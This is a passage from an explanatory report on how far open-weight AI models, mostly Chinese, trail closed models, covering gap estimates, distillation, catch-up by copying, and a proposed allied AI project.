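The best evidence on followers comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. Most of the best ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each one became public after the first public closed model with the same score or better. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

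These figures count from the release of the weights, which can exaggerate the lag. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that customers could already use the model online on 23 October, when it would have been only 52 days behind. By 3 December, however, nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

Other estimates are mostly a little higher.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
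|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. The difference between them suggests that followers do better on tests they can prepare for, so the smaller estimates may understate how far behind they are. The leaders also have stronger models that they have not released. If an American company has used a model internally for three months before its release, a follower three months behind the public version is six months behind the company. But some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed, so the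 open-weight gap may overstate how far behind China is.

It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap had been smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

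### Can a late starter catch up by copying?

Knowing what is possible can save a follower a great deal of work. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*, 2025). DeepSeek still had to work out how to build such a model, but it knew that the approach worked.

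Followers may also learn directly from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports complaints that Chinese companies do this with American models. @IT reports that within a week of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, the White House stepped up such accusations and threatened sanctions. Chinese companies also do original research, so it is hard to tell how much of the catching up is due to distillation.

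A slower rival can stay close to the leader by copying it, but copying alone never puts it ahead. Suppose a rival does research at half the leader's speed. If the two start at the same point and the rival copies nothing, it is 12 months behind after two years. If it can copy each advance after four months, it is never more than four months behind.

If the leader pauses for a year, the rival draws level after four months and then has nobody to copy. Its own research runs at half the leader's speed, so it is four months ahead when the pause ends. If its research were as fast as the leader's, it would be eight months ahead. A leader can therefore pause with less risk if the follower depends on copying. A national project that kept its best models secret might slow the follower down even without a pause.

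For the same reason, a follower loses little by starting late if it has enough chips and skilled people. It can skip the methods that failed and copy the ones that worked. Computing power is harder to acquire than methods. Similarly, the Soviet Union had the design of a plutonium bomb long before it had the plutonium.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) considers what a late project by American allies would take. Leicht wrote it in June, just after a US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for customers worldwide. He argues that if the most advanced AI becomes essential to a country's security, and the United States can cut off access at any time, allied countries will need a leading model of their own. He calls himself a sceptic and says readers can take the essay as either a plan or proof that the idea is absurd.

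No single ally could pay for the project, so Leicht proposes a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he thinks they depend too much on the United States to be reliable members at first. The coalition would have money and industry, but no leading laboratory and too few chips. The United States could break it up by offering individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a way that is hard to reverse.

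Copying the leaders' methods would not solve the coalition's shortage of chips. Suppose the coalition takes two years to build a data centre that can match today's largest training run. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, the leaders' runs will be 16 times as large by then, and the coalition will be two years behind in computing power. To be only four months behind, it would have to plan from the start for a run ten times as large as today's largest.

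Leicht points out that even companies much closer to the front have struggled. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, was renting computing power to its competitor Anthropic. The coalition might do better to aim for a model a few months behind the best, which would cost less and still protect its members if the United States cut them off. Such a model would be good enough for most commercial uses, but it would be a poor defence if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the leader gained a decisive advantage within weeks.
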